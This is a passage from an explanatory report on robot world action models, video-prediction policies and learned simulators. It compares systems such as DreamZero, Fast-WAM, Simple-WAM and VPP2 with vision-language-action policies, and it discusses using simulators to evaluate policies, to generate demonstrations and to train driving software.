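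But the generated video has to be good, and developers mostly build video generators to make attractive clips. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 50 pictures of robot workspaces, each with an instruction, to the generator Wan2.1. An automatic grader rated only 4% of its clips as following the instruction. After they trained the generator further on captioned videos of people and robots handling objects, the rate was 90%.

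### From video to motor commands

The oldest design generates a video, then infers the actions from it. UniPi, which Yilun Du and colleagues published in 2023, generated a clip of the task from an instruction and a picture, then passed the clip to a separate inverse dynamics network. In the kitchen counter example, UniPi would generate a clip of a hand carrying the cup around the wine glass, and the inverse dynamics network would compare each frame with the next to infer the hand's movements. Errors in the clip therefore lead to errors in the robot's movements.

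Video Prediction Policy, from 2024, passes the video model's internal features to an action network without finishing the clip. *W2A* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for UniPi and Video Prediction Policy on CALVIN, a simulated test that gives a robot five instructions in a row in a setting absent from its training. UniPi completed all five in 4% of trials, and Video Prediction Policy in 76.9%. Video models had improved in the meantime, so the design probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

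Many of the WAMs of 2026 generate the video and the actions together by diffusion, in one network. During training, engineers mix both with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x + \tau\,\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the clean video codes and actions, and $\tau$ is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict $\epsilon - x$, the direction from the clean version to the noise $\epsilon$. To act, it starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction, producing a short video and the matching commands.

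### DreamZero

Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA built DreamZero this way and described it in February 2026. It has 14 billion parameters, almost all from Wan2.1, and generates 1.6 seconds of video and 48 motor commands at a time. After the robot carries out the commands, real camera images replace the generated ones in the network's memory, so mistakes in one stretch of video don't carry over into the next.

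Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings of people steering the AgiBot G1, a mobile robot with two arms, through tasks in 22 places such as homes, restaurants and supermarkets. They retired a task after 50 recordings and gave the operators an incentive to think of new ones, whereas robot datasets often repeat each task many times from similar starting positions. They also trained a separate version of DreamZero for the Franka arm on the public Droid recordings.

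NVIDIA's researchers compared DreamZero with two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, in places and with objects that were new to all three models. The AgiBot tests used 80 trials per model for each set of tasks, and the test of new Franka tasks used 40. The "progress" score gives partial credit for an unfinished task.

| Test | DreamZero | Better of the two VLAs |
|---|---|---|
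| AgiBot, 10 trained tasks, progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, 10 new tasks, progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, 20 new tasks, progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, 20 new tasks, full success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The new AgiBot tasks included ironing, painting and untying shoelaces. DreamZero did best at taking a hat off a mannequin, with 85.7% progress.

Ye and colleagues' main claim, that DreamZero generalises more than twice as well as the best VLAs, is based on partial credit for tasks on one robot. On the Franka, DreamZero completed nine of its 40 attempts at new tasks, compared with five for GR00T and three for π0.5, and differences that small could be chance. However, partial credit probably overstates the VLAs' ability, because they often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

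### Was the comparison fair?

The comparison favoured the VLAs in some ways. The ones in the table had already trained on thousands of hours of recordings from other robots, while DreamZero had trained on none. All the models then trained on the same recordings for the same number of steps. VLAs that started without the data from other robots made almost no progress on any AgiBot task.

That last result is weak evidence of how the two approaches compare on data that suit both. Ye and colleagues enlarged a VLA to 14 billion parameters to match DreamZero, and it scored 0% on easy tasks such as picking up fruit, compared with 50% for DreamZero. The VLA had evidently learned nothing useful from 500 hours of recordings. Ye and colleagues had collected those recordings on the theory that varied data suit a WAM, which appears to be right. When all the models trained further on 12 to 40 hours of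 demonstrations of a single task, the pretrained VLAs did about as well as DreamZero at folding shirts and clearing tables, and were clearly worse only at packing fruit.

Two other groups have since tested the released Franka versions of DreamZero and π0.5, with very different results. *ZimaBlue* (2026), from the Joy Future Academy, reports nearly equal success rates of 53.6% for DreamZero and 54.4% for π0.5 over 12 tasks with ten trials each. *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (Jo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 56% for DreamZero and 16% for π0.5 over ten tasks with five trials each. Two members of the second group had also worked on DreamZero.

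DreamZero scored about the same in both tests, but π0.5 scored more than three times as high in *ZimaBlue* as in Jo and colleagues' test. The tasks may explain the difference. Jo and colleagues included pouring, folding and covering an object with a towel, whereas *ZimaBlue* has more moving and stacking of objects and opening of appliances, which are closer to what most robot data contain. If the tasks are the reason, the results fit the claim that video helps most with unusual motions. But differences in cameras or settings could have had the same effect, and finding out would take a larger test on a shared set of tasks.

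### Human video and a new robot

DreamZero can also learn from action-free video. Ye and colleagues recorded 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks and trained DreamZero to predict it, while continuing to train on the original robot data. Progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video from a different robot instead, it rose to 55.4%.

These gains are promising but uncertain. Each has a standard error of about 12 or 13 percentage points if we treat the test runs as independent, so a gain of 16 or 17 points could be due to chance. The improved versions also had 10,000 more training steps than the original. The videos showed the same nine tasks that the robot then attempted, so the experiment tests whether a robot can learn a task by watching it, not whether watching people makes it more capable in general.

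Ye and colleagues adapted DreamZero to the YAM, another two-armed robot, by training the model further on 55 recordings, about 30 minutes of play across 11 tasks. The YAM could then follow instructions to pick up and place objects that were not in those recordings, including pumpkins and teddy bears. The YAM and the original robot look alike on camera, and both have simple two-jaw grippers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a robot hand with fingers would probably need more data.

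Most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in the generated video. In one trial, the instruction was to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard. DreamZero instead generated a video of one hand passing the marker to the other, and the robot made the same movements. This suggests that the inverse dynamics were working and that better video prediction would improve the robot's behaviour.

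### Seven plans a second

The first version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to generate 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds, or about 7 Hz, on two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre processors. The robot carries out one set of commands while the network generates the next. Some VLAs run faster, at over 20 Hz, on an ordinary graphics card.

Part of the speed came from using one pass through the network instead of four. At first this lowered progress at clearing a table from 83% to 52%, because the network had to choose actions while its video was still mostly noise. Ye and colleagues then trained it with video that was on average seven-eighths noise, and progress recovered to 74%, so a robot can evidently act fairly well even when its video prediction is far from finished.

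### Does the robot need to predict while it acts?

Fast-WAM, which Tianyuan Yuan and colleagues published in March 2026, learns to predict video during training but skips that step when the robot is acting, processing only the current image to choose actions. On familiar tasks it did about as well as policies that generate future video as they act, with a fraction of the computation. If that held for all tasks, video prediction would be useful only during training.

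*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, September 2026) tested this by comparing two versions of the same policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Both versions had the same video model, training data and training budget, and they differed only in whether the action network could use the part of the video network that represents the future.

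On familiar tasks, the version with access to the future succeeded 97.75% of the time and Fast-WAM 96.85%. Their results differed more on the other tests. The table also includes Simple-WAM, which Zhou and colleagues designed after seeing the results.

| Test | Full prediction | Fast-WAM | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cameras, lighting, wording and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
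| New tasks, no examples | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, seen only in action-free video | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |

The most striking difference is in the last row. Zhou and colleagues withheld one group of tasks at a time from the action training but still trained the video network on clips of them. The full version learned most of those tasks from the clips alone, while Fast-WAM learned almost nothing. This is probably because the clips mainly improved the video network's representation of the future, which Fast-WAM's action network cannot use. None of the versions could do much with a new task without examples of it.

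### One pass over noise

Generating video of the future takes ten passes through the video network. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of passes and kept everything else the same. On one group of LIBERO tasks, with only one pass, the policy scored 26 percentage points higher than Fast-WAM under changed conditions and 90 points higher on tasks seen only in video. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points on any test.

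This may seem odd, since the first pass starts from pure noise, but the training objective suggests an explanation. When $\tau = 1$, the noisy input $x_\tau$ is just $\epsilon$ and contains no information about the future. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is then

$$\epsilon - \mathbb{E}\left[x \mid \text{current image}, \text{instruction}\right]$$

In the first pass, the network has to estimate the average of all the likely futures from the current image and the instruction. For the cup, this average would be a blurred clip of something cup-shaped moving towards the tray. The later passes turn the blur into one sharp clip, but most of the detail they add, such as the grain of the counter, doesn't affect where the hand should go. The robot benefits from preparing a prediction and doesn't need the finished clip.

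When Zhou and colleagues filled the future positions with zeros instead of noise, success on tasks seen only in video fell from 97.2% to 9.8% in one group. The video model had learned to turn noise into video and had never trained on zeros.

Simple-WAM is trained specifically to process noise in a single pass instead of generating a video. It takes 75 milliseconds to produce a set of actions, compared with 62 for Fast-WAM and 287 for full prediction. It performs better than full prediction under changed conditions, perhaps because an unfamiliar camera angle can introduce errors into a generated video but doesn't affect noise.

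All these figures come from simulation, but Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried the three designs on a real two-armed robot, with 30 trials per task. The robot had seen one task, storing objects in a given order, only in action-free video. On that task, Simple-WAM succeeded 87.8% of the time, full prediction 68.9% and Fast-WAM 10.0%. The robot had already practised storing blocks and moving objects in order, so it had to combine skills rather than learn a new one.

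*Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from a single pass over noise. Adding one to a version of Fast-WAM built on a different video model raised success under changed conditions only from 53.6% to 58.5%. Also training the video network to summarise how the robot's actions had changed the scene between two images raised success to 76.7%, but the same training without the pass over noise reached only 54.8%. The video network's forecast covers everything in view, so the policy may need help to pick out the part that concerns the task.

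Jo and colleagues' policy, DreamFree, can forecast without starting from noise. At run time it processes only the current image, as Fast-WAM does. Its encoder first learns to reproduce, from a single image, the features that a frozen video generator computes from the whole clip, including the future frames. DreamFree succeeded at 71.7% of simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.2% without this training and 44.4% for Fast-WAM. After the encoder trained on videos of longer tasks without action labels, success on those tasks rose from 0% to 21.7%. It stayed at 0% when the encoder learned from the same videos by ordinary video prediction.

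Fast-WAM's weakness may therefore be that nothing in its training forces the features of the current image to contain a usable forecast. W2A, a policy from Zhang and colleagues, goes furthest in removing the video model. It copies some of the video model's features into a separate action network during training and then discards the video model. W2A completed an average of 4.30 of the five CALVIN instructions, almost the same as Video Prediction Policy's 4.33. But CALVIN tests familiar kinds of task in a new setting, whereas Fast-WAM fell furthest behind the other designs on tasks seen only in video.

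### WAMs against VLAs in late 2026

Papers that introduce a new WAM usually compare it with VLAs and with other groups' WAMs. Comparisons by testers who built none of the systems are more trustworthy, because those testers had no reason to tune one system more carefully than another. All figures below are success rates.

| Test | VLA | Another group's WAM | The testers' own WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
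| LIBERO under changed conditions (Zhou and colleagues) | π0.5: 84.4% | LingBot-VA: 70.5% | Simple-WAM: 79.5% |
| LIBERO with objects and goals recombined (Guo and colleagues) | π0.5: 26.8% | Cosmos Policy: 10.5% | VPP2: 63.9% |
| Simulated kitchens (Jo and colleagues) | FLARE: 66.4% | Cosmos Policy: 67.1% | DreamFree: 71.7% |
| RoboDojo, 42 simulated two-armed tasks (Guo and colleagues) | Xiaomi-Robotics-1: 13.9% | OpenWAM-α: 11.9% | VPP2: 32.3% |
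| Real two-armed robot, 10 kinds of new task (Guo and colleagues) | π0.5: 40.0% | Fast-WAM: 20.5% | VPP2: 58.5% |

The testers' own WAM comes first in four of the table's five rows. Without it, the VLA would come first in four of the five. These results are evidence against the view that starting from a video generator is enough to make a robot generalise.

However, the VLAs were trained on far more robot data. π0.5 had more than 10,000 hours of it, according to *ZimaBlue*, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had 100,000. VLA-Adapter, a small VLA without such data, scored 59.0% on LIBERO under changed conditions. Fast-WAM scored 53.8%, full prediction 67.7% and Simple-WAM 79.5%, also without large-scale robot pretraining. Video seems to substitute for some of the robot data a VLA needs. It can't always make up the whole difference, since Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also beat *ZimaBlue*'s own WAM on RoboCasa365,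 another set of simulated household tasks.

WAMs have a clearer advantage when the only examples of a task are action-free videos. A standard VLA learns nothing from these, so π0.5 stayed at 9.4% on the new LIBERO tasks where Simple-WAM reached 73.6%. The advantage may not last, because VLAs are changing. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey from November, describes some that learn from such video by inferring a code for the action between frames, and others that predict the future. π0.7, a successor to π0.5, uses a small world model to generate pictures of its next sub-goal, and FLARE, the VLA in the kitchen row, trains on features of future images. With VLAs also using prediction, it will at some point be hard to separate the two kinds of system well enough to compare them.

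### VPP2 and more relevant video

VPP2 has the best results in the table, and Guo and colleagues attribute them to how it learns to predict. Most WAMs predict a fixed length of video, which may show only a fraction of what the instruction describes. VPP2 first learns from clips that each cover one complete step of a task, with a caption detailing which hand moves, which object it handles and how. Its robot videos followed instructions 90% of the time, compared with 42% when it learned from fixed-length clips instead. Guo and colleagues then reduce the generation of eight seconds of video to a single pass, which takes about 0.12 seconds, and train an action network on the result.

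On the real robot, VPP2 was the best of the three systems at nine of the ten kinds of task. Guo and colleagues had trained π0.5 and Fast-WAM further on all the recordings from that type of robot in VPP2's data, but VPP2 also learned from a much larger collection of human and robot videos. The result therefore supports VPP2's combination of design and training data, but doesn't show how much the design contributed. On RoboDojo, the runner-up to VPP2 in Guo and colleagues' comparison was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which is neither a VLA nor a WAM, with 22.5%.

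LingBot-VA 2.0 is the successor to the WAM in the table's first row. According to *ZimaBlue*, its developers train a network on video and actions for robot control from the start instead of adapting a video generator made for other purposes.

*ZimaBlue* also contains the most direct test of whether more video helps. It trained four versions of one WAM, starting from a 5-billion-parameter video generator and finishing with the same training on Droid. Only the data used in between differed. The results below are for the 12 real tasks from the DreamZero comparison, four of which had unfamiliar lighting, backgrounds or clutter.

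| Data before the final training | All 12 tasks | The 4 changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the video generator's own | 36.1% | 15.0% |
| 6,000 hours of robot recordings | 46.1% | 22.5% |
| The same, plus 60,000 hours of first-person video | 66.9% | 35.0% |
| The same, plus 120,000 hours of first-person video | 77.8% | 57.5% |

A faster version of the last model still succeeded 75.0% of the time while updating its actions 30 times a second on a consumer graphics card, so a WAM doesn't have to be as slow as DreamZero.

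With ten trials per task, the smaller differences in the table are uncertain, and the versions with more data also had more training. But the overall rise is far too large to be chance, and most of it came from video with no motor commands. The first version scored well below π0.5's 54.4% on the same tasks, although it had also started from a video generator. Whether a WAM beat the VLA depended on how much relevant video it had learned from.

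## Can a learned model replace real-world testing and data collection?

Robot researchers often test a policy only ten or twenty times per task, because somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt. A learned simulator is a world model that takes the place of the robot and its surroundings. It could remove that limit, because a policy can attempt a task in it thousands of times without anybody resetting the objects. Researchers can now use the best simulators to rank policies with good accuracy, and some policies learn almost as well from generated demonstrations as from real ones. But developers still need real recordings to build the simulator, and real trials to find out how often the robot will succeed.

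### A policy and a model in a loop

To test a policy on the cup task, an engineer gives the world model a picture of the counter. The policy outputs a movement, the world model generates the camera images that would follow, and the policy uses those images to output its next movement. This repeats until the cup reaches the tray or time runs out.

Researchers call this a closed-loop test. In an open-loop test, the model only has to predict the results of a fixed list of movements. A closed-loop test is harder because the model's errors affect the policy's next movements. If the model draws the cup a centimetre too far to the left, the policy reaches too far to the left, and the model then has to predict the result of a movement that the real robot would not have made. Hou and colleagues therefore consider closed-loop tests closer to what robots need.

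A hand-written physics engine can run the same loop, but it gets different things right.

| | Physics engine | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | Persist and keep their shape | May appear, vanish or deform |
| Cloth and liquids | Hard to model | Learned from recordings, like everything else |
| Appearance | Often visibly artificial | Close to a real camera image |
| A new scene | Somebody has to supply shapes, weights and friction | One picture may be enough |
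| Judging success | The engine knows where everything is | A person or another network has to judge the video |

### Google DeepMind's test of its own robot policies

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is one of the most thorough comparisons between a learned simulator and real hardware. The team further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings so that it predicts images from a sequence of robot poses. The resulting model generates the views from four cameras together, which helps keep them consistent. The team used it to evaluate eight versions of a Gemini Robotics VLA on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a snack bar into a pocket of a lunch bag, and checked the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

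In ordinary scenes, each policy was tested on the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction in the model and on the robot. People judged whether each eight-second video showed a success. The model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones, but the predicted rates were too low.

To measure errors in the ranking, Choromanski and colleagues use the "mean maximum rank violation":

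$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{model orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\bigr]$$

Here $R$ is a policy's real success rate. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time on the robot, and 50%, 30% and 35% in the model. The model ranks the last two in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 5 points, so the score is $(0+0.05+0.05)/3$, or about 0.03. This is close to the ideal of zero, although every predicted success rate is 20 to 30 points too low.

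The researchers also tried scenes unlike those in the policies' training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the first picture, then built matching scenes on a real table. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce success the least and new objects to handle would reduce it the most, with new backgrounds in between. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, which is only moderate evidence because there were so few conditions. When the researchers compared five policies, the predictions were better for toys and backgrounds than for new objects, where every policy did badly.

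The videos also helped explain failures. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

A learned simulator can also show scenes that would be dangerous to set up. In one generated scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers reproduced both mistakes on a real robot using props, so the method can find real hazards, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate how many it would miss.

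Veo was weakest at simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The rollouts were also sometimes too short for the cup task, which could easily take longer than eight seconds.

### From rankings to success rates

Other learned simulators err in the opposite direction, by overestimating how well policies perform. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, tested four kinds of policy on four tasks, with 20 starting positions per task. Scores in the model correlated strongly with scores on the robot, but on three of the tasks the policies tended to do slightly better in the model.

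*ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for another video model, Ctrl-World. The line that best fits its results is

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.82 \times \text{real success} + 10.5$$

with both rates in per cent. By this line, a policy that always failed on the robot would still succeed about 10% of the time in the model, while one that always succeeded would score only about 93%. Before the model trained on recordings of failures, the first figure was 18%. A likely reason is that robot recordings mostly show successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them tends to generate successes.

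A few real trials can correct for this. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of a thousand simulated attempts. An engineer then runs the policy on the real robot in 50 of the same scenes, and it succeeds in 40 of them, compared with 32 in the model. The model underestimated the success rate in those scenes by 16 percentage points. Adding 16 points to the original 60% gives a better estimate of the real success rate, 76%.

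How many real trials this saves depends on whether the policy succeeds in the same *scenes* in the model and on the robot. If the outcomes in individual scenes have a correlation of $\rho$, many simulated trials can reduce the number of real ones by a fraction of about $\rho^2$ at best. A correlation of 0.5 saves at most about a quarter of them, and 0.9 at most about 81%. The high correlations above are between average success rates, and a model can get the averages right while being wrong about which attempts fail. In 2025, Apurva Badithela and colleagues combined real trials with a physics simulator in a similar way and saved 20 to 25% of the real trials, which is useful but still leaves most of them necessary.

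### Good enough to rank, unsafe to optimise against

A model that scores every policy 20 points too low still ranks them in the right order. The policies in these tests had also learned from real robot data, so their movements were mostly similar to those in the models' training data. Neither advantage is guaranteed once a policy trains inside the model.

Suppose a model wrongly shows the cup rising whenever the gripper closes within a centimetre of it. If none of the eight policies being compared tends to close its gripper early, the model will still rank them correctly, so the ranking test won't reveal the error. But a policy trained inside the model could learn to exploit that error.

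Choosing a policy by its simulated score is a mild form of the same thing. Wang, Syed and colleagues suggest that their simulator lets developers select promising policies without real experiments. This is reasonable for a shortlist of policies trained on real data, as theirs were. It is riskier when choosing among a thousand versions, because the winner's simulated score is probably too high. The developer should still test the winner on a robot.

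### Does better-looking video help?

In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether more attractive video leads to better decisions. A base policy, usually a vision-language model, proposes several plans. A video model predicts what the agent would see under each plan, and a scoring step chooses the best one. The agent replans after each new view. The tests ran in conventional simulators, so the video models had to predict a simulated world rather than the real one.

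The table compares two video generators, SVD (1.5 billion parameters) and Wan2.1 (14 billion), with the vision-language model alone. "Adapted" means the researchers trained the generator further on recordings of actions and their results.

| Predictions from | Identifying a partly hidden object | Finding the place in a photograph | Moving objects with an arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 50.3% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
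| SVD | 57.7% | 40.3% | 44.0% |
| SVD, adapted | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Wan2.1 | 58.3% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1, adapted | 62.6% | 45.1% | not reported |

The small adapted model did better than the large unadapted one on all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality. They measure controllability by how closely the predicted images match what the agent sees after acting, so it might be fairer to say that accurate predictions matter more than attractive ones. One exception is that the best score for identifying objects, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that they controlled only with text and did not adapt.

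The world model added only four successes in 200 attempts at moving objects. Predicting how a room looks from a different position is apparently much easier than predicting what happens when a gripper touches something. The world model helped a weaker base policy much more, raising its success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%, but that only matched the vision-language model working alone.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, scored 14 models on 16 measures of video quality and on how useful they were for generating training data, evaluating policies and planning. It similarly found that models with high visual quality often did not perform well in these uses.

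*BWM* (2026) reports results on the benchmark's training-data test, in which each model generates 25 demonstrations for each of two simulated tasks. A policy trained on data from the general-purpose generator Wan 2.2 succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 58% for WoW, the best of the earlier models listed, and 94.5% for BWM. Training on the benchmark's "real" data gave 71.5%. The only two tasks were adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell, so this is weak evidence that generated data are better in general.

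### Teaching robots with generated demonstrations

In DreamGen, a world model produces demonstrations for a policy to copy. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, describe four steps:

1. Train a video generator further on recordings of the robot.
2. Give it a starting picture and an instruction, and generate a video of the robot doing the task.
3. Use inverse dynamics to estimate the motor commands behind the video.
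4. Train a policy on the videos and the estimated commands.

UniPi also inferred commands from generated video, but it did so while the robot was acting. DreamGen generates the video and infers the commands beforehand, so slow video generation doesn't slow the robot down.

The table shows average scores for NVIDIA's GR00T N1 policy on three kinds of robot, with partial credit on some tasks. The smaller sets contained about 10 real demonstrations for most tasks, and the larger ones 40 to 100.

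| Robot | Few real demonstrations | Few real plus generated | Many real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, 4 tasks | 37% | 46% | 69% |
| Franka arm, 3 tasks | 23% | 37% | 57% |
| SO-100 arm, 2 tasks | 21% | 45.5% | 38% |

Generated data helped on all three robots, but more real data helped much more on two of them. The SO-100 was the exception because of a single task, playing noughts and crosses.

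DreamGen is more impressive on tasks with no real demonstrations. The GR1 robot's recordings showed only picking and placing. After training on generated videos of 14 new behaviours, such as watering flowers and opening a laptop, the robot's average score on those behaviours rose from 11.2% to 43.2%. In ten places where nobody had recorded the robot, the score rose from 0% to 28.5%, and the researchers only had to photograph the starting scene there.

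Generating the demonstrations took a lot of computing. Jang and colleagues used 1,500 graphics processors for 54 hours to generate 240,000 demonstrations for 24 simulated kitchen tasks, or about 20 minutes of processor time per demonstration. Adding these to 30 original demonstrations per task raised the success rate from 17.4% to 23.3%. Using 100 original demonstrations per task instead, 1,680 more in total, raised it to 32.1%. Newer systems are much quicker. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) reports that generating a demonstration takes 24 seconds, compared with 60 seconds to collect one by hand.

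### Real and generated data in equal amounts

In Interactive World Simulator, a person steers a simulated robot while watching the generated video, so the computer can record the motor commands directly instead of guessing them. The simulator runs at 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card and stays stable for over ten minutes. Wang, Syed and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task, either all generated or all real, and compared their average scores over five tasks, one of which was simulated.

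| Policy | Trained on generated data | Trained on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

The paper describes performance as comparable, which is fair for the first two policies. But π0.5, the only VLA in the table, did almost 16 points better with real data, possibly because it had already trained on many real camera images, so flaws in the generated ones did more harm.

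The method also doesn't necessarily save work, even when quality is equal. To build the simulator for each real task, someone first had to play with the robot for about six hours and record some 600 episodes, six times the 100 demonstrations it replaced. A person then had to steer the simulated robot through every new demonstration. The method saves robot time only if developers reuse the simulator, for example to collect many more demonstrations or test many policies.

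*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026) presents 3D World Simulator, which needs about two hours of recordings per task. It predicts how a three-dimensional scene changes and then draws the scene from any angle, including that of a camera on the robot's moving wrist. Averaged over 200-step rollouts, its errors in object geometry were 28% smaller than those of the best video model tested. It also predicts readings from fingertip touch sensors. In a part-assembly task, policies trained on 100 generated demonstrations with touch did about as well as those trained on 100 real ones with touch, and much better than policies trained on real images alone.

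### No real demonstrations at all

Some developers build simulations of real places automatically, so that a policy can learn without any real demonstrations. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports that a policy trained from scratch on its simulated data put a real pot on a stove 99% of the time. A second policy stacked real dishes 100% of the time, but it started from a version of π0.5 that had trained on real recordings from the same type of robot.

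World Labs makes broader claims in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), which describes their approach with SceniX, a robotics simulation company it acquired in July 2026. The system captures a real robot, its surroundings and some demonstrations, reconstructs them as a simulation, and varies the objects, lighting, friction and camera positions. World Labs says that policies trained entirely in these simulations work on real robots for hours, that simulated tests predict which policies will do better, and that this combination is a first.

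The policies may need no real training data, but the simulations start from recordings of the real task. World Labs also shows a simulated and a real robot packing a box using the same sequence of commands, with closely matching results. This open-loop test doesn't show how well the match would hold if a policy responded to the simulated images. SimFoundry's results also cast doubt on the claim to be first, at least for training.

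### Cars

Companies already use learned simulators to develop driving systems. These simulators suit driving better than handling objects, because a car mostly has to avoid touching things, and cars can record vast amounts of video along with the driver's steering and braking.

A recording alone can't test new driving software properly. If the new software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recording still shows the view from the original position. A world model can generate the view from the car's new position.

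In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Mitchell Goff and colleagues at the driver-assistance company comma.ai describe how the company trains a driving policy in a learned simulator. Human drivers seldom drift far out of their lane, so a policy that only copies recordings gets little practice at steering back. In the simulator, the policy's own mistakes move the car, and the world model generates what the camera would see. The world model also receives images from a few seconds later in the original recording, which help it work out a path back to where the human driver ended up. The policy learns to follow that path.

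The company tested these policies on real roads and has used the approach in openpilot, the driver-assistance software it gives to customers. This is good evidence that driving skills learned in a model can transfer to the road. But a human has to supervise openpilot, so these results don't show that simulated tests are enough for a driverless car.

Waymo, whose cars drive without a human driver, introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It is adapted from Genie 3, a 2025 Google DeepMind model that generates an environment from a text description and lets a user move around in it in real time. Waymo's version produces both camera images and lidar readings, which measure distances with lasers. Engineers can change the car's actions, the layout of the scene, or conditions such as the weather. They can also turn ordinary dashcam or phone video into a simulation.

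Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The model reportedly also helped the company introduce its cars in 11 US cities. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a comparison of its cars' behaviour in the model and on the road, like the one Google DeepMind published for robot arms. It could use its driving records to make that comparison for ordinary traffic, but it will have very few records of events as rare as an elephant in the road.

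## Does learning a model save experience?

A learned simulator can replace real trials only because somebody has already recorded the data to build it. World models are said to make agents "sample-efficient", or able to learn from little experience. They often do save the kind of experience that is hardest to get, such as time on a real robot. But the saving usually depends on a great deal of some other resource that is easier to get, and researchers have repeatedly matched it by improving methods that don't practise or plan in a learned model.

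### What the small numbers leave out

Claims about efficiency can refer to any of five quantities:

- real interaction, meaning the agent's own trial and error
- recorded actions, such as logs of people steering a robot
- action-free video
- imagined steps, which a model predicts
- computation

The table separates them for four systems from earlier sections. Each system looks economical if we consider only the figure in bold.

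| System | Real interaction | Recorded actions | Action-free video | Imagined steps and computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | None | **Under 62 hours** | Over 1 million hours | 8,000 predictions to choose one action |
| Dreamer 4 | **None** | 2,541 hours | None besides the recordings | Practice inside the model; 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips |
| DreamZero, on a new robot | None | **30 minutes**, after 500 hours on another robot | The web video behind its 14-billion-parameter generator | Two data-centre processors to run it |
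| DayDreamer, learning to walk | **1 hour** | None | None | Imagined states in batches of about 16,000 |

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) is the only one of the four that used no simulator, demonstrations or earlier data, but its robot trained on far more imagined states than real ones. Five training batches contained more imagined states than the 72,000 steps the robot took in its hour of real practice.

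Pretraining on internet video can still be worthwhile, because the video already exists and many robots can share one network trained on it. Robot time is scarcer, and Wu and colleagues note that many hours of learning wear the hardware out. But V-JEPA 2-AC's ability to move cups depends on that pretraining as well as on its 62 hours of robot video.

An agent with a world model can also need less data for other reasons. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 outperformed VPT, OpenAI's earlier Minecraft agent, with about a hundredth of the data. VPT had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube play, with another network estimating the players' actions. But a policy that imitated the recordings available to Dreamer 4, without a world model, also outperformed VPT, so the hundredfold saving isn't evidence for world models.

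### Why a model might need less data

Learning a model saves experience partly because, as LeCun points out, a reward is only a single number. If the robot arm misses the cup and knocks a spoon off the counter, the reward is zero, but a world model still learns from how the spoon slides and falls.

One model can also serve many goals. Suppose a robot without a model needs four hours of practice for each new task, while a robot with one needs ten hours to learn how the kitchen works and then half an hour per task. After two tasks, the robot with the model has used more time, 11 hours instead of 8, but after twenty it has used 20 hours instead of 80. This assumes that the first ten hours included the objects and movements the later tasks involve.

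The agent still has to discover what earns a reward. One of Wu and colleagues' robot arms received a reward only for grasping a ball or dropping it in the right bin, and it began to improve only after about two hours.

### A proof for linear systems

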